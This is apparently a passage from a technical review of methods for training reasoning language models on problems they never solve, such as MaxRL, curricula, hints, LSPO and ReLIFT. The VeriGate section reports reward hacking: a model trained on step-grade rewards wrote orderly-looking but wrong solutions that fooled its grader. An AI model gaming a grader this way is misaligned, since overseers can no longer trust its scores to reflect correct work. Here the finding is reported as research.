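A denser reward could give credit for each well-chosen experiment, as Murphy and Saenz did for informative questions to patients. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards a model for how much each experiment is expected to narrow down a set of hypotheses, and can include the information gained from the next few experiments. A model could then learn from a useful first experiment even if it never reached the right conclusion. But outside a simulation, as with real patients, nobody knows the probabilities required for this calculation, and scientists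 investigating something new may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet.

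## What can be done when the base model never succeeds?

Training barely helped Lorup's model with the five kinds of puzzle it had never solved. A developer facing such a problem can change the attempts, the training problems, where each attempt starts, the reward, or the model. Most of these changes add information that a success-or-failure reward doesn't provide, such as an easier version of the problem or part of a solution.

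Sometimes ordinary training is enough, because the model improves on other problems that use the same skills. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) follows 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. During GRPO training, the share that the model solved within eight attempts rose to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps, then levelled off and was still below 25% after 1,200 steps. A remedy is worth using only if it solves more of such problems than ordinary training does.

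A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 5% on it. Experiments on "unsolvable" problems therefore usually include some that the model can solve occasionally, and it is much easier to get the model to learn these than problems it solves once in a million attempts.

### More attempts, or more weight on rare successes

Sampling more attempts requires no outside help except a reliable checker, but the compute needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. At a success rate of one in a million, the model needs a million attempts on average for one success, or about 10 billion tokens if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. If all 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had been spent on this one problem, they would have produced about five successes.

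A developer can also move attempts from easy problems to hard ones. If the model always solves half of its training problems, moving the attempts on those problems to the other half doubles the attempts on each hard problem. Going from 16 attempts to 32 raises the chance of a success from 56% to 81% for a problem with a 5% success rate, but only from 16 in a million to 32 in a million for a problem with a success rate of one in a million.

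MaxRL, the algorithm proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the number of attempts the same but gives more weight to each rare success. Like GRPO, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, but it then divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. One success among eight attempts gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.125 = 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. One success among 128 gets an advantage of 127, compared with about 11.

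In one experiment, the researchers trained a very small model to find paths through a million mazes. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128. They also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. MaxRL raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO lowered it when k was large. Throughout training, the MaxRL models found at least one correct solution to a larger share of the problems than the GRPO models did.

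At a success rate of one in a million, though, only about one in 7,800 groups of 128 attempts contains a success for MaxRL to reinforce.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making attempts more varied would help Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve mathematics problems that it had failed 128 times. Rewarding the model for spreading its probability over more tokens made its output increasingly random without helping it solve noticeably more of the problems. Relaxing the clipping that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability had the same result. Training the model directly to improve pass@k did worse than ordinary training.

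### Which easier problems help

Easier problems can teach a skill that the hard problem also needs. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a graph puzzle in which several branches lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version has 10 branches of 10 points each.

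Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version. If it could have followed a long branch accurately to the end, choosing branches at random would have succeeded about one time in ten. It therefore probably lacked that basic skill as well as a good way to search.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone, and none earned any reward:

- **Dr. GRPO**, a variant of GRPO, had no successes to reinforce.
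- **VinePPO** tries to identify useful steps by restarting the model partway through its attempts and measuring how often it then succeeds. Every restart failed, so every step looked equally useless.
- **Rewarding Progress** makes a similar estimate with a second model. When the second model could solve the hard graphs, the method did give credit to some steps, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the two models worked too differently.
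- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** trains the model to succeed at least once in a group. It strongly discouraged the failed attempts, which also led to repeated characters.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, which the base model already solved about 20% of the time. Their success makes a programming mistake less likely, although the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods.

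They then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing the hard graphs with equal numbers of easier ones:

| Easier graphs added | Did the model learn the hard graphs? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | Yes | Learned a search that also worked on larger graphs |
| 2 branches of 5 points | No | Often checked only two branches before answering |
| 5 branches of 2 points | No | Looked up the end point in the list, without searching |
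| All three kinds | Yes | Learned every kind in the mixture |

An easier problem helps only if the method that solves it also works on the hard one. Since this is difficult to judge in advance, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty. A model trained only on easier graphs, with five branches of five points, solved about 65% of the hard ones.

### When easy problems get in the way

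Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Training on 256 hard problems alone raised the model's success rate on them to 13.6%. The rate reached only 8.2% when they added 256 easier problems, and 2.2% when they added about 1,000.

They attribute this to ray interference, in which problems that already earn reward dominate the training. This happens partly because the expected update has the success rate p as a factor. A problem that the model solves 30% of the time produces large updates from the start, and these can pull the shared weights in a direction that doesn't help with a problem it almost never solves.

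The graph puzzles differed only in size, so the same search worked on several of them. The mathematics problems had no such connection. In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with one easy problem. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one at first, but an unrelated one slowed it greatly. If the length of training is fixed, adding easy problems also leaves fewer attempts for the hard ones. In a mixture of 1,000 easy and 256 hard problems, about one attempt in five goes to a hard problem.

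A curriculum tries to avoid this by changing the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measures how many attempts the current model needs for each problem, up to 256. In each of three rounds, it fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond that limit. It then applies GRPO to a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

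The researchers tested this curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It raised pass@256, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base versions failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that they had solved before.

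This is stronger evidence of new solutions than a rise in pass@1, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone produced them, because the model first trained on the teacher's solutions. Some starting scores also look suspiciously low. A Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, compared with 40% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. If attempts hit the length limit or the checker rejected the format of their answers, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish and format an answer.

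### Easier problems written by models

A graph problem can be made easier by using a smaller graph, but an olympiad problem has no parameter that sets its difficulty. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model solves the hard problem and then writes easier problems that together cover the skills needed for the hard one. If these problems do not help the student models, the teacher tries a different set.

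A model can also write easier problems for itself. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the model writes three for each hard problem, such as a special case or a version with fewer conditions. A copy of the model that is given worked solutions to these easier problems then acts as the teacher. The method needs no answer key, but without one, a mistake in an easier problem can enter the teacher's reasoning unnoticed.

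The most useful easier problems seem to stay close to the original. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examines which model-written problems helped most with 100 difficult competition problems. Most of the best ones used smaller numbers or simpler conditions, and very few required the same trick in a different setting. For counting the ways to cover a 2 × 40 board with dominoes, for example, a 2 × 4 board would probably help more than a different counting problem.

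### Starting from part of a solution

If someone has already solved the hard problem, the developer can give the model the beginning of the solution and let it find the rest. Qu and colleagues call their version of this method privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). "Privileged" refers to the solution, which the model will not have after training, and "on-policy" means the model still writes every attempt itself.

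One method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. It cuts the solution at several evenly spaced points and uses the shortest opening from which the base model can finish the problem at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contain only the hard problem. The other half also contain the hint, with an instruction to study it and continue from there. The reward depends only on the final answer, and training never makes the model imitate the hint.

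The table gives success rates on the 256 hard problems for models trained with and without hints. Both were tested without hints. The figures in brackets are for 16 attempts.

| Training problems | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% (32.9%) | 15.5% (42.5%) |
| 256 hard and 256 easier | 8.2% (23.8%) | 14.3% (38.9%) |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easier | 2.2% (25.1%) | 14.0% (36.4%) |

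On the hard problems alone, hints only slightly improved the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the model solved many more problems within 16 attempts. Hints helped most when easier problems would otherwise have dominated the training. In the largest mixture, hints also raised the model's score on HMMT, a difficult student competition, from 37.0% to 40.5%, while its AIME 2025 score hardly changed.

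Some of these problems had nonzero coverage. Qu and colleagues chose problems that the base model had failed 128 times, but this method also selects some problems that the model can solve and failed by chance. In fresh attempts, the model succeeded 0.57% of the time and solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore find successes on some of them, and it made considerable progress. The experiment is good evidence that hints help when successes are rare, but weaker evidence about problems that the model could never solve on its own.

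### Why the skill remains when the hint is gone

Suppose every successful attempt has to pass through some useful halfway point. The success rate is then

p = (chance of reaching the halfway point) × (chance of finishing from there).

A hint starts the model halfway through a solution, so training can reward it for finishing. After this training, the model still has to reach the halfway point by itself when it has no hint, but it is much more likely to succeed from there.

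The model in the earlier ten-step calculation gets each step right half the time, so it completes the whole calculation in about 0.1% of attempts. If a hint supplies the first five steps, the success rate rises to 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. If practice with the hint then raises the model's accuracy on each of the last five steps to 90%, it completes all five 59% of the time. Its success rate without the hint is now 0.031 × 0.59 = 1.8%, about 19 times the original rate. Successes without the hint are now frequent enough for training to reinforce the first five steps as well.

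Qu and colleagues add that reasoning models often go back over earlier work. A model that starts from a hint may check the supplied steps, derive them again or return to the start of the problem. When it does, it also practises from points in the solution it could reach without the hint.

They tested this by training a model with an instruction to continue from the hint, a partial solution, without repeating or referring to it. Compared with the model trained with the original instruction, this one solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it, and its unhinted solutions had less in common with the hints. These results support the explanation, although the new instruction may have changed the attempts in other ways.

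By the same calculation, hints fail if the model almost never reaches the halfway point by itself. If its chance of getting there is one in a million, its success rate is still only one in a million even when it always finishes correctly from that point. This could happen if the opening contains the crucial idea and training with the hint doesn't teach the model to produce it. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to use them.

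A very small hint may not be enough. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) replaces single steps in a model's attempts with steps from a teacher. On problems where all five attempts had failed, replacing one step often did not make the attempt succeed, probably because the attempt contained several mistakes.

Ding's method, LSPO, uses the reference solution without putting it in the prompt. When every attempt on a problem fails, LSPO briefly trains a small add-on to the model on the reference solution. The model tries the problem again with the add-on, and its successful attempts replace some of the failed ones. GRPO then updates the original model, and LSPO discards the add-on. This gave a usable training signal in about 43% of the groups of attempts that would otherwise have had none.

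Over five pairs of training runs, LSPO improved the average of 16 mathematics scores by 3.8 percentage points. Each score was the best of up to about 100 checks during a run, so the absolute scores are higher than they would be for a model chosen in advance. Ding scored both methods this way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual scores.

### Credit for correct steps

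A reward for partial progress can distinguish between failed attempts, as the experiments with film quotations and rubrics showed. For a mathematics problem, a process reward model can grade each step of the reasoning. VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, uses one only when every attempt in a group has failed, and uses ordinary GRPO whenever the checker finds both right and wrong answers.

VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. Suppose one failed attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Both first steps score 0.9, but their totals are 1.8 and 1.2. VeriGate compares these totals with the average over all steps in the group, so it reinforces the first step more strongly in the attempt that continued well. The total also grows with the number of steps, which could reward padding.

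The overall gains were modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but this figure averages relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark with a low starting score. The smaller model's average score over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and the larger model's rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

Training a model on step grades alone can be much worse. When Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores together and used the result as the whole reward, the smaller model scored only 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. It had learned to write responses that looked orderly to the grader but contained basic errors. A second grader, which had played no part in training, exposed the difference:

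| Training reward | Score from the training grader | Score from the second grader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

VeriGate produced reasoning that the second grader rated more highly, but it did not increase the number of correct answers. On the problems that GRPO had left unsolved, better steps had not yet led to full solutions. The grader was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

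A reference solution can make step grades more reliable. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit as an attempt reaches successive points in the reference solution. A failed attempt may stop gaining credit where it departs from that solution, but a promising attempt that takes a different route may also stop gaining credit.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests whether a judge model can work without the reference answer. The judge looks for the step where a solution goes wrong, and a wrong answer can earn up to half the reward of a right one. This worked as well as using the reference answers on the full set of training problems, but less well on the problems that the base model mostly failed.

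### Teaching the missing solutions

Imitation can raise the probability of a solution that the model would almost never sample. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) uses it in a method called ReLIFT. During reinforcement learning, ReLIFT sets aside the hardest questions and collects worked solutions for them. Once it has enough solutions, it fine-tunes the model on them and then returns to reinforcement learning. The developer therefore needs full solutions only for the questions where reinforcement learning has stalled.

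Whether this works depends on how well the solutions suit the model. In a blog post about the graph puzzles, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts also helped. Worked chains similarly helped with the digit operations F and G. In both cases, the solutions followed a short, regular procedure.

Fine-tuning on complete human solutions to hard mathematics problems worked much less well for Qu and colleagues. Their model then solved the 256 hard problems only 2.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its AIME 2025 score fell from the base model's 48.1% to 33.9%. When they instead fine-tuned on the opening of the human solution followed by the model's own successful ending, the success rate on the hard problems was 5.1%. With reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the model could solve barely more of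 the hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone.

A high score after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good starting point for reinforcement learning either. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges the common assumption that the best model before reinforcement learning will also be the best afterwards. It compares models trained on different amounts of similar data, and models trained on different datasets with the same procedure.

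The assumption can fail. Suppose one fine-tuned model always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first model scores higher, 50% against 30%, but every group of eight attempts it makes at a problem is either all successes or all failures, which provides GRPO with no training signal. About 94% of the second model's groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can learn from them.

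Too much fine-tuning can push a model toward the first pattern. Qu and colleagues found that after many passes over the human solutions, their model memorized them and varied its attempts too little. When they stopped earlier, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer should therefore measure both the average score and how many training problems produce mixed groups.

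Mid-training can teach the underlying skills more broadly, without a solution to each hard problem. Extra mathematical text at this stage helped the model that Bansal and colleagues trained. But mid-training requires a large amount of relevant text, and that text may not contain the idea needed to solve a particular problem.

### When nobody has a solution

Several of these remedies are unavailable if no person or model has solved the problem:

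| Remedy | Outside information | Use on a problem nobody has solved |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, or MaxRL | A reliable checker | Yes, if successes are not too rare |
| Easier problems | Easier versions with checkable answers | Yes, if they require the same skill |
| POPE or LSPO | Part or all of a solution | No |
| Step grading | A grader, sometimes with a reference solution | Possible, but the grader may be wrong |
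| ReLIFT | Worked solutions | No |
| Mid-training | Relevant text | Yes, if the text teaches the missing skills |

Using a stronger model as the teacher helps only with problems the teacher can solve. MagicBeanStalk discards any problem for which none of its teachers finds a verified solution. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* avoids this limit by using solutions to easier problems as the hint. A mathematician could similarly prove a special case of an open conjecture and give the model that proof as the hint, but the model might still be unable to prove the general case.

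An unsolved problem may not have an answer key either. A proof checker can verify a new proof, and a test program can measure whether new code runs faster, but nobody can compare a model's numerical answer with a correct answer that is unknown. A developer without a checker would have to rely on a grader, and the graders in these experiments did worse on hard problems.

All the experiments here used problems with known answers, and most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. Training on easier problems looks like the most promising remedy for an unsolved one, because it enabled a model to learn a task on which it had earned no reward. But Prakash and Buvanesh could generate graphs of any size and knew that the same search would solve them. For an open research problem, a developer would first have to find out which easier problems require the same idea.
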